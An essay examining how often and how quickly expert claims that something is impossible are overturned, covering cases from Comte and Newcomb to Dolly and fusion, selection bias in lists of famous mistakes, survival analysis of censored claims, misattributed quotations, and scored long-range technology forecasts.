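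The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the Independent article. The longest of their four flights lasted 59 seconds and covered a little over half a mile through the air, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. Newcomb could have replied that half a mile isn't a long distance. By October 1905 the brothers had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, and Scientific American's report mentioned Newcomb's "demonstration". The gap is eight weeks, two years or nearly eight years, depending on what counts as the kind of flight he meant. Newcomb's claim about known means was false by any of these measures, unlike Rutherford's, which was true.

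Hardly anyone noticed at first. The Wrights stopped flying in October 1905 and did not fly in public until 1908. Newcomb reprinted his demonstration in the 1906 book, more than two years after it had been proved false. Even Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic. He later confessed that in 1901 he told his brother Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years", and said that the shock of flying two years later made him distrust himself and avoid all predictions. The quotation site QuoteWise gives the passage at length. As with Szilard's traffic light, the only evidence for this is his own memory. But in May 1900 he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", as Today in Science History records. His estimate of fifty years probably reflected a bad season with the 1901 glider, which had produced much less lift than the brothers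 expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the remark well known among people who worry about AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a major technology very often seems decades away five years before it appears, sometimes even to its inventors. His other example was Fermi, who he said was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. This figure turns round the ten per cent chance in Szilard's story, and it makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. Yudkowsky also believed Fermi had later said that net power from fission was fifty years away, but admitted he had lost the citation.

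Yudkowsky's point, like MIRI's about flight in 1750 and 1850, was that an expert who can't see how to build something may feel the same two years before it arrives as fifty years before. He did not claim that "fifty years" usually means two. People had also said that flight was decades away when it really was. Two examples don't show how often a technology is much closer than experts think, and Yudkowsky picked both from technologies that arrived soon afterwards.

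A short gap doesn't prove that the forecaster was wrong. One commenter on the essay imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game. Inventions are similar if the *hazard rate*, the chance that something happens in the next year if it hasn't happened yet, stays constant. If that rate is 2 percent, "fifty years on average" is the correct forecast every year until the invention arrives, yet there is always a 4 percent chance that it arrives within the next two years (1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04). Wilbur's case was different because he could change the odds. He and Orville built a wind tunnel that autumn, tested many wing shapes, and replaced the lift figures that had misled them.

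### Cloning a mammal

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a biologist removes the nucleus from an egg and replaces it with one from a cell of the animal to be copied. If the egg develops, the offspring has the donor's nuclear genes. Biologists had done this with frogs since the 1950s. First and Prather explain in a review of the field that the method worked with nuclei from very young embryos but seldom with nuclei from specialised tissue. As an embryo grows, its cells switch different genes on and off, and the egg has to undo those changes before the nucleus can direct development from the beginning.

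In 1981 Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe reported three live mice from such transfers, using nuclei from the inner cell mass, the small group of cells in an early embryo that becomes the animal's body. James McGrath and Davor Solter then developed a better method than injecting a bare nucleus with a needle. They removed the nucleus inside a small piece of cell membrane and used a virus to fuse both with an embryo whose own nucleus they had taken out. Robl and First put the new method's efficiency at more than 90 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent at best for the old one. Even so, neither McGrath and Solter nor several other groups could repeat the 1981 result.

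In *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, McGrath and Solter (1984) moved nuclei from successive stages of the mouse embryo into one-cell embryos and observed how far these developed in the laboratory. Nuclei from two-cell embryos could support growth to a morula or blastocyst, a ball of cells a few days old, but nuclei from four-cell embryos, eight-cell embryos and the inner cell mass could not. McGrath and Solter ruled out the membrane and fluid transferred with each nucleus as the cause of the failures. They concluded that the nuclei rapidly lose totipotency, the ability to direct the development of a whole animal. Later writers usually quote the paper as saying that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible.

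The experiment was careful, but this conclusion went well beyond it. McGrath and Solter had tested one species and one type of recipient, a fertilised egg. Fertilised eggs later proved to be poor recipients in other species too. An unfertilised egg has a much better supply of the proteins that reset a nucleus. After fertilisation, many of these proteins collect inside the egg's own nuclei, so removing those nuclei also removes the proteins. The mouse was also a difficult animal to start with, because its embryo begins using its own genes at the two-cell stage, several divisions earlier than a sheep embryo does. That leaves very little time to reset a transferred nucleus.

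In 1986 Steen Willadsen reported that he had used unfertilised eggs to produce lambs from the cells of early sheep embryos. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland then tried cells from an adult. They starved the donor cells to stop them dividing, which put the nuclei into a resting state that the egg could reset more easily. They made 277 attempts with cells from a ewe's udder, and one produced Dolly in July 1996.

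Willadsen's lambs are a closer match than Dolly for what McGrath and Solter said couldn't be done, because they had tested only nuclei from embryos. The gap between the paper and the lambs is two years. Most people would end it with Dolly, which makes it nearly twelve.

### The median of six reversals

| Expert | Date | Claim | Kind of claim | First demonstration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
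| Comte | 1835 | Nobody will ever learn what stars are made of | Impossible in principle | Elements identified in the Sun, 1859 | 24 years |
| Newcomb | October 1903 | Known materials, machines and forces cannot carry men long distances by air | No known means | The Wrights' first flights, December 1903 | 8 weeks |
| Rutherford | September 1933 | Power from the atom is "moonshine" | Not practical | First reactor, December 1942 | 9 years |
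| Bethe and Peierls | 1934 | Nobody is likely ever to observe a neutrino | Not practical | Reines and Cowan, June 1956 | 22 years |
| Einstein | December 1936 | There is "no hope" of directly observing one star acting as a lens for another | Not practical | Sahu's team, June 2017 | 80.5 years |
| McGrath and Solter | December 1984 | Simple nuclear transfer cannot clone a mammal | No known means | Dolly, July 1996 | 12 years |

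The median gap is 17 years, halfway between 12 and 22. Other reasonable endpoints don't change it much. If we count Willadsen's lambs instead of Dolly and the 1979 galaxy lens instead of the 2017 observation, the median is about 15 years. If we instead use the later endpoints of Atwood's long flight and electricity from a reactor, it is 20.

The choice of cases matters far more. The table includes only claims that failed, so the 17-year figure can only show how long famous mistakes lasted before somebody exposed them.

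### Chess and fusion

Experts have been too optimistic as well. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, 39 years after the prediction and 29 years after the deadline. The chess master David Levy made a better forecast in 1968, when he bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet.

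Simon and Newell also seem to have misjudged how a computer would become chess champion. They were interested in programs that used rules of thumb, as people do, to avoid considering every move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Yudkowsky argues that its victory mostly showed that a machine could play excellent chess without techniques that would transfer easily to other problems. Deep Blue arrived later than Simon and Newell had predicted, even though it required less progress towards general intelligence than some people had expected.

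Fusion power is even further behind schedule. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955 that someone would find a way to release this energy in a controlled way within two decades. By 1975 nobody had got as much energy out of a controlled fusion experiment as they had put in. The Joint European Torus, a machine in Britain that held hot fuel in a magnetic field, reached 16 megawatts of fusion power in 1997, but heating the fuel took 24 megawatts.

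In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it delivered to the target. However, the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the fusion output was only about 1 percent of the energy supplied. As with Rutherford's proton beam, each reaction released a lot of energy, but the experiment as a whole used far more than it produced.

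As of October 2026, no power station runs on fusion. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in southern France, is due to reach full operation with its intended fuel in 2039, according to a 2024 timetable, but it is not designed to generate electricity. If the 2022 experiment counts as the event Bhabha predicted, he was off by 47 years. If he meant a practical source of power, his prediction is still unfulfilled after 71 years and is a censored case.

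Knowing how a technology works in principle is evidently a poor guide to how long the engineering will take. Bhabha had far better grounds for optimism about fusion than anyone had about atomic power in 1933, because physicists understood how fusion powers the Sun and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But fusion still doesn't supply electricity more than seventy years after his speech, whereas a fission reactor was running within ten years of Rutherford's.

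### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion in a glass vessel on a laboratory bench. They passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Their result seemed to disprove the view that fusion required temperatures of millions of degrees.

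Physicists immediately asked about the neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they release on average about 3.65 million electronvolts, and roughly half of the reactions produce a neutron. One watt of heat would require about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, which would produce nearly a trillion neutrons. That many neutrons would probably have killed anyone who stood next to the vessel for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, so either the heat did not come from ordinary fusion or there was no excess heat.

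Some laboratories announced supporting results within weeks, but a few soon withdrew their claims. Teams at the California Institute of Technology, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Britain's Harwell laboratory found nothing convincing. Neither did a panel for the US Department of Energy in November 1989, and a second review in 2004 reached largely the same conclusion. From 2015, Google funded a new attempt by about thirty researchers. In 2019 they reported no evidence of cold fusion, although they thought related work on metals and hydrogen was still worth doing.

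A list of overturned impossibility statements compiled in April 1989 might well have included cold fusion, with a gap of zero. Including the mice reportedly cloned in 1981 would have been a similar mistake. Other laboratories failed to repeat either result, so a list should date a demonstration only after another laboratory has confirmed it. Cloning later succeeded by another method, but cold fusion still hasn't. A failed replication refutes a particular demonstration but doesn't rule out other methods.

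### Claims that still stand

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, which it considered impossible, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect the angle. After 251 years, all four problems remain unsolved in the sense the inventors and geometers intended. Nineteenth-century physicists turned the rule against perpetual motion into the laws of thermodynamics. Mathematicians of the same century proved that nobody can solve the three geometry problems with only an unmarked ruler and a compass.

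If we count the four refusals as impossibility statements and add them to the six reversals, the median gap rises from 17 years to about 52. Neither the Academy's list nor the table of reversals is a fair sample, but the increase shows how much a few claims that still stand can change the median.

Newcomb compared flight to those geometry problems, asking whether engineers might one day have to give up on flying as mathematicians had given up on squaring the circle. The comparison failed because the mathematicians' proof covered every possible construction with ruler and compass, while Newcomb's argument covered only enlarging one design without flying it any faster.

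Newcomb was right about some other inventions. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. He sided with the scientists, and nobody has since shown that explosions bring rain. In the chapter on flight, he also dismissed a plan to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, because no known substance would resist the pressure outside. For a steel sphere to float this way, its wall could be only about one twenty-thousandth as thick as its radius. Even a perfect sphere that thin would buckle at less than 1 percent of atmospheric pressure. Nobody appears to have flown such a balloon in the 123 years since. Almost nobody quotes this claim, although it is about known means, like his claim about aeroplanes.

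Claims that rest on a well-tested law of nature have the best record. Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905 rules out sending a signal faster than light, and nobody has managed it in 121 years. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 kilometres away, arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The team later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing system, and corrected measurements in 2012 agreed with the speed of light.

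An expert can base a claim on a true law and still be wrong by misapplying it. Newcomb appealed to a true law of scale but overlooked what speed could do. Comte's claim sounded as final as the rule against perpetual motion, but it rested on his untested assumption that light could not reveal chemistry. Claims that something will never be practical or never be observed are the most likely to be overturned, because they depend on future instruments, materials and budgets as well as on physics. Einstein had the physics of the lens right when he saw "no hope" of observing the effect, but he could not have known what a telescope in orbit would be able to measure in 2017.

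## How the choice of examples changes the answer

The six reversals from Comte to Dolly have a median gap of 17 years, but adding four claims that still stand raises it to about 52. *Selection bias*, a familiar problem in political science, is error that comes from choosing cases in a way that depends on how they turned out. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested the arguments of three well-known studies of comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions from the original study each time.

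### How selection gets in

When an expert wrongly calls something impossible, its eventual arrival gives people an event to write about, which a correct prediction does not. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader noted in *Navasky's Satire*, a column from the Reagan years, that newspapers widely report experts' predictions but seldom check on them later.

Fast reversals also make better stories than slow ones. The astronomer Richard Woolley became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956 and told the press that space travel was "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the next year. Most people quote only the 1956 remark, but Woolley had said much the same in *Nature* on 14 March 1936, when he reviewed a book about rockets and called the whole scheme "essentially impracticable". Measured from the review, the gap is 21 and a half years. Arthur C. Clarke tells the story in *Profiles of the Future*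 (1962), and Fabius Maximus' blog post *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) includes a shortened version of the chapter.

The length of the gap also depends on which event counts as the arrival. Sputnik, an uncrewed satellite, is a fair test of the 1936 review because the book it reviewed had discussed satellites. But "space travel" suggests passengers, and Yuri Gagarin did not fly until 1961. If Woolley meant travelling to another world, the gap runs to the Moon landing of 1969. Someone who picks the endpoint afterwards can choose the one that makes the expert look worst.

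In any large field, somebody will say something extreme. If, to use invented numbers, each of 50 experts has a 2 percent chance of calling a coming technology absurd in front of a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, even though the other 49 may say nothing foolish. Clarke wrote that scientists around 1900 were "almost unanimous" that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. But Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was building a flying machine at the time, and Clarke credits Octave Chanute and others with publishing the basic facts of aeronautics. Newcomb is now treated as representative of the whole profession because he wrote the most quotable dismissal.

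Most lists leave out claims of impossibility that still stand, because the technology has no arrival date to record. Some failed claims are missing too. Clarke complained of the "remarkably selective memories of the pessimists", who could switch from calling spaceflight impossible to saying they had always believed in it. If experts who were wrong hide their earlier statements, a list will contain too few claims that proved wrong.

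People who expect long gaps can select their examples just as easily by listing only late promises, such as Simon and Newell's chess champion and Bhabha's fusion power. A list of failed predictions on Bilkent University's website includes the aviator Eddie Rickenbacker's forecast that cars would have folding wings within a few decades. Clarke could be listed too, because he wrote in a Caltech magazine in about 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. He also expected that within ten years homes would have a console through which anyone could exchange text and pictures with anyone else. This came true a decade or two late, but it described a home computer on the internet well, so an admirer could list it as a success.

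A list of late promises can't show how often experts are too optimistic, because it excludes promises kept on time, such as Comte's forecast about the distances of stars.

### A hundred invented statements

The size of the effect is easier to see when we know the whole history, so all the numbers in this example are invented. Experts make 100 impossibility statements on the same day. Forty of them are true and nobody ever overturns them. The other 60 fall at random, after 40 years on average. This means that each has a constant hazard rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. The number that have fallen after *t* years is then

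60 × (1 − e^(−t/40))

- after 10 years: 60 × (1 − e^(−0.25)) ≈ 13
- after 50 years: 60 × (1 − e^(−1.25)) ≈ 43

To find a median gap, we need the time at which half of the chosen group had fallen. If that half is *m* statements, turning the formula round gives

t = −40 × ln(1 − m/60)

| Which statements are counted | Number counted | m | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fell within 10 years | 13.3 | 6.6 | about 5 years |
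| All that fell within 50 years | 42.8 | 21.4 | about 18 years |
| All 100 | 100 | 50 | about 72 years |

A writer who chooses dramatic examples will report a gap of 5 years, while a more careful writer who tracks down every reversal of the past half-century will report 18. Their arithmetic will be correct, but both figures are far below 72 years.

Even someone with the full list couldn't calculate the 72-year median after only 50 years. By then 43 statements have been proved wrong and 57 have not, so the list shows only that the median is more than 50 years. About 17 of the 57 will eventually be proved wrong, but they can't yet be told apart from the 40 that never will. The final answer also depends heavily on how many statements are true. If 45 of the 100 are true instead of 40, the median rises from 72 years to 96. If 50 or more are true, there is no median, because fewer than half the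 statements will have been proved wrong by any given date.

The chance that a claim on this list will be overturned also falls with age, from about 1.5 percent in its first year to about 0.7 percent in its 51st, because most of the false claims have been overturned by then. Long survival is therefore some evidence that a claim is true, provided that people have kept trying to overturn it.

### Using the claims that still stand

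Real statements date from different years, so some have had a century to be proved wrong and others only a decade. Medical trials also have censored cases of this kind, which doctors commonly analyse with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* explains this method, which counts each patient for as long as doctors know the patient is alive, then stops counting that patient without assuming a death.

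Applied to impossibility statements, the estimator is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n), over all the gaps up to t at which statements fall

Here S(t) is the estimated share of statements that last longer than *t* years, *d* is the number proved wrong at a particular age, and *n* is the number that had reached that age without being proved wrong and were still under observation. In a made-up example of seven statements, four were proved wrong, after 2, 9, 24 and 60 years. The other three, which experts made 15, 40 and 90 years ago, have not been proved wrong.

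| Age in years | What happened | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fell | 7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| 9 | Fell | 6 | 5/6 | 0.71 |
| 15 | Still standing today | | | 0.71 |
| 24 | Fell | 4 | 3/4 | 0.54 |
| 40 | Still standing today | | | 0.54 |
| 60 | Fell | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 90 | Still standing today | | | 0.27 |

Between the ages of 9 and 24, *n* drops from 6 to 4 because one statement fell at 9 and another is only 15 years old, so nobody can know yet whether it will reach 24. The estimated median is 60 years, the age at which S(t) first drops to 0.5 or below. Leaving out the three statements that still stand would give a median of 16.5 years, and treating them as if they had all fallen today would give 24.

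The median estimate of 60 is shaky because there are so few cases. It depends on a single statement that was proved wrong when only two were still under observation. If that statement had not yet been proved wrong, S(t) would never fall below 0.54 and the median could not be estimated.

The estimator also assumes that censoring is unrelated to outcome, so a statement that drops out of observation at 15 years must have the same prospects as the statements of that age that remain. *Enhancing Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Survival Prediction through Multi-Omics Integration* lists the usual reasons for censoring in medicine: the patient withdraws, the doctors lose touch, or the study ends. Censoring because the study ends usually doesn't bias the estimate, but if patients withdraw because they feel worse, the survival estimate will be too high.

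For impossibility statements, the assumption could fail in either direction. Claims that still stand after only a short time are recent, and an estimate that relies on old claims for the later years could misjudge how long they will last. If experts have become more careful since Newcomb's day, recent claims are more likely to last than old ones, and the estimate will be too short. It will be too long if technology has sped up. A historian may also lose track of a claim because engineers gave up on the technology, and such claims are the most likely to last.

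No formula can correct for statements that are missing from the list. If the list contains only reversals, no cases are censored, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator just gives the share of statements that had lasted to each age. For the six reversals from Comte to Dolly, it would still give a median of 17 years.

### Where the famous quotations come from

Many of the quotations in circulation passed through *The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky. Navasky, the editor of *The Nation*, had founded an "Institute of Expertology" to compile experts' errors, and he asked the public for examples. Nader printed the institute's address in his column, along with samples from Navasky, including Woolley's "bilge" and a record company's rejection of the Beatles. According to Penguin Random House's page for a later edition, the book contains a couple of thousand examples of expert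 error.

Nader treated the project as satire, and its subtitle, *The Definitive Compendium of Authoritative Misinformation*, accurately describes what readers were asked to send. They could not submit correct predictions, so the number of examples reflects how hard people looked for mistakes, and we can't calculate an error rate from it. By contrast, the novelist Irving Wallace and his children asked experts in various fields for new predictions (Skeptical Inquirer, 1997).

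Cerf and Navasky did not always check what they printed. One of their entries was "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which they attributed to Charles Duell, the US Commissioner of Patents, in 1899. The company TRW used the line in a 1985 advertising campaign, and Samuel Sass, a retired librarian, wrote to ask where it came from. Sass (1989) recounts in *A Patently False Patent Myth* that TRW referred him to *The Experts Speak*, whose source note cited an earlier book, *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), by Chris Morgan and David Langford. That book gave no source and did not name Duell.

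In his real report for 1899, however, Duell noted that the number of patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527, asked Congress to improve the patent system, and quoted President McKinley on the country's need for invention. Two years later he appeared in a New York newspaper article headed "Chances for the Inventor", according to Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015).

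The story may have grown out of something an earlier commissioner wrote. In 1843 Henry Ellsworth told Congress that progress in the arts "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". The historian Eber Jeffery concluded in 1940 that this was a rhetorical flourish, since the rest of the report asked for more space and predicted advances in telegraphs, railways and farming. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, shows that the exact words later credited to Duell appear in a comic magazine, *Punch's Almanack* for 1899, where an office boy says them to a visiting genius who has asked for a clerk to examine patents. Nobody has shown whether or how the joke became attached to Duell. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reported that many researchers had examined the tale and found no significant evidence for it.

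*Facts and Fallacies* is also the earliest known source for "I think there is a world market for about five computers", which people usually credit to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, was looking for an older source. IBM says somebody misunderstood a speech that Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to stockholders on 28 April 1953. He said that IBM had shown its plans for a machine called the 701 to about 20 possible customers. The company expected orders for five and got orders for 18.

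If IBM is right, people turned a story about beating a sales target into a forecast for the whole world, dated it ten years too early, and usually attributed it to the elder Watson instead of his son. The IEEE Computer Society calls the quotation "probably apocryphal" in its biography of the elder Watson. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that his biographer Kevin Maney checked about half a dozen famous quotations from the technology industry and found only one genuine.

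Many lists quote the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* found no authentic source for those words, but Kelvin did doubt that anyone would fly. On 8 December 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, which had shrunk to three members, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*. He wrote to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who was trying to revive the society, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from any of the trials he heard of.

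IPBiz's *Lord Kelvin (1895): Heavier than air flying machines impossible* (2007) reproduces a Wikipedia passage in which the Wright brothers prove the doubtful version false "a mere eight years later". The genuine letter would give a shorter gap of seven years and nine days, but it doesn't meet the definition of an impossibility statement, which has to be public. It was a private refusal to join a club, and Kelvin wrote that he lacked faith, which is weaker than saying that flight was impossible. Whoever produced the popular version turned this private doubt into a claim about what physics allows, much as newspapers did with Rutherford's statement when they dropped "in these processes".

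### Clarke's first law

Clarke's First Law, from *Profiles of the Future*, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints part of the chapter in which Clarke called the law a "fact of observation". He said at the start that it was instructive to see where prophets had succeeded and "even more instructive to see where they have failed", and nearly all the examples that followed were failures.

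Clarke sorted these failed predictions into two types. In a *failure of nerve*, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. His examples include Newcomb and most of the scientists who mocked spaceflight. In a *failure of imagination*, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered yet. Comte did not foresee the spectroscope, nor Rutherford a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start.

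Clarke has no category for experts who say "impossible" and are right. He knew that they existed, because he remarked that the sceptics of 1878 were attacking the light bulb and not "some wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion". His examples leave out perpetual motion, where experts' claims of impossibility have held up best.

His law would also look true for any list of undated claims. A single working machine can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but only a mathematical proof can show conclusively that such a claim is right. After 50 years, 43 of the 100 invented statements have been disproved and none has been proved. An observer who counts only settled cases will find that the experts were wrong every time, although 40 of the 100 statements are true.

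Several of Clarke's own cases are weaker than they first appear:

- In 1926 A. W. Bickerton called the "foolish idea of shooting at the moon" basically impossible, because a gram of nitroglycerine holds only a tenth of the energy that a gram of anything needs to escape from the Earth. Clarke replied that the fuel doesn't have to escape, only the payload, and ended the gap in 1959, when a Soviet probe hit the Moon. But the blog's editor notes that Bickerton was discussing a cannon. His reasoning was still bad, but nobody has ever shot anything to the Moon from a gun, so on that reading his claim has stood for a century.
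- In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American war research, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years" and that nobody in the world knew how to make one. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957. Bush was right about what people knew, and whether he was wrong about the date depends on whether twelve years counts as "many".
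- In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that a very long-range rocket could carry too little to be worth building. Clarke conceded that this was true that spring. It stopped being true in the summer, when the atomic bomb made a small payload worth delivering.

The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell is a much better example. In January 1941 he calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to bring one pound back from the Moon. Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of its fuel to counter gravity near the ground. Robert Goddard had published better results more than twenty years earlier. Even so, Campbell concluded only that it was "over-optimistic" to say that the Moon seemed closer than television had a hundred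 years before.

The word "elderly" barely narrows the law. Clarke joked that in physics, mathematics and astronautics it meant over thirty, which includes nearly every scientist distinguished enough to quote. Woolley is an exception, since he was 29 when he wrote the review in *Nature*.

Clarke could have drawn a very different law from other examples in the same chapter. Roger Bacon described flying machines in the thirteenth century, more than 600 years before anyone flew one. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of the automatic computer and spent much of his life and fortune trying to build one, but the machine tools of the day were not good enough, and electronic computers appeared only in the 1940s. Clarke thought that, without the war, even atomic power might have taken "the better part of a century" after the discovery of fission. From these cases, a reader might conclude that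 a visionary's prediction will very probably come true, but only after the visionary has died.

### What a selected case can prove

Clarke's examples can still refute the rule that whatever leading experts call impossible will not happen, as Rutherford's case did for Russell. One genuine counterexample is enough to refute that rule, no matter how it was found.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell quoted a report in which AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He replied that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity". His reply assumes only that experts are sometimes wrong and that the loss would be very large.

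But how much precaution to take depends on how often experts are wrong, and examples of their mistakes don't show that. The two thousand examples in *The Experts Speak* are no better evidence that experts can be wrong than a single example is. Scientific American's *Expert Opinion Can't Be Trusted if You Consult the Wrong Sort* argues that scientific experts are mostly right. If so, Clarke's law is wrong, but Russell's argument is unaffected.

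Selected failures can also suggest what to check in a new claim. Campbell's is a reason to check whether the expert has assumed an unusually bad design, and whether somebody has already published a better one. Correct predictions are still needed for comparison. Newcomb argued from the limits of known means against both the aeroplane and the vacuum balloon, and so far he has been wrong only about the aeroplane. Anyone who studied only that case might take such arguments as a sign that the expert will soon be proved wrong.

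Woolley's 1936 review of a book by P. E. Cleator shows how little an example can settle about a new case. Cleator had asked readers to remember that people once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. Woolley answered that such an analogy "may be misleading". He was right about the logic, since the Wright brothers' success was no evidence that a rocket could reach orbit. The evidence came from calculations by Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth, which showed that a rocket could get there with known fuels.

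## Collections of expert forecasts scored afterwards

Checking every forecast in a complete old list avoids much of the selection bias in collections of famous mistakes, because the experts wrote their forecasts before they knew the outcome, and dull successes count as much as spectacular failures. Researchers have scored several such lists. Most of the compilers asked when something would happen, so the lists contain many predictions that a technology will arrive and few claims that one is impossible.

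Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasting exercises for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge, and even for clear ones it can be hard to find out what happened. Forecasters rarely state how confident they are. There is usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so we can't tell whether they predicted something difficult or something obvious. These problems weaken some results much more than others. Most of the arguments about long-range forecasting that Muehlhauser had seen were purely anecdotal, which is worse evidence than these exercises provide.

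### The first large Delphi survey

In 1963 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used a *Delphi survey* to collect forecasts for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In a Delphi survey, experts give anonymous forecasts over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Gordon and Helmer also shared the reasons behind extreme answers, without names, so that nobody could sway the group by reputation or forceful speaking. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives the results, which include forecasts of scientific and technological breakthroughs. Other researchers have since used the Delphi method thousands of times.

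The study is famous for its method, and no item-by-item score of its forecasts seems to be in general use. Ten years later, RAND published a severe review of the method, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that people should stop using it until experiments had established its principles. Sackman was criticising the procedure rather than counting wrong forecasts, so his review doesn't show how well the 1964 panel did. Gordon (1989) described most of his own early ideas about what the field would accomplish as naive in retrospect.

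### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded, and listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century, 33 years later.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge all hundred. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains, each judge worked independently and gave every forecast a grade from 1 to 5:

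- 1: a remarkable prediction that has come true
- 2: a good prediction that has come true
- 3: not yet
- 4: just wrong
- 5: "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread use of computers in business were among the four best. The four worst included human hibernation for months at a time and nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

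This rule can produce odd results. If four judges give a forecast a 1 and the other four give it a 3, the average is 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't come true. If seven judges give it a 2 and one gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and it fails, although seven of the eight think it has come true. The judges disagreed most about the vaguest items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The true share could therefore be some way above or below 45 percent.

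A very high share of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations would have had to arrive before 2000 to match their confidence. They wrote that for each innovation a responsible opinion could be found that gave it a great likelihood of arriving by then, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. This might mean merely that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser found better evidence in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of about 83 percent. If the second list went up to 83 percent and the main list was more likely still, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 of their hundred innovations to arrive. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to general-knowledge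 questions are usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that two leading forecasters expected too much. However, the list included only innovations they expected to arrive, so the score could show which ones came late or never, but not whether they had dismissed something that later appeared.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. In each survey, experts estimate when hundreds of possible developments will happen over roughly the next 30 years. The 1971 survey covered 644 developments and received 2,482 responses. The official forecast for each development is the median year that respondents gave.

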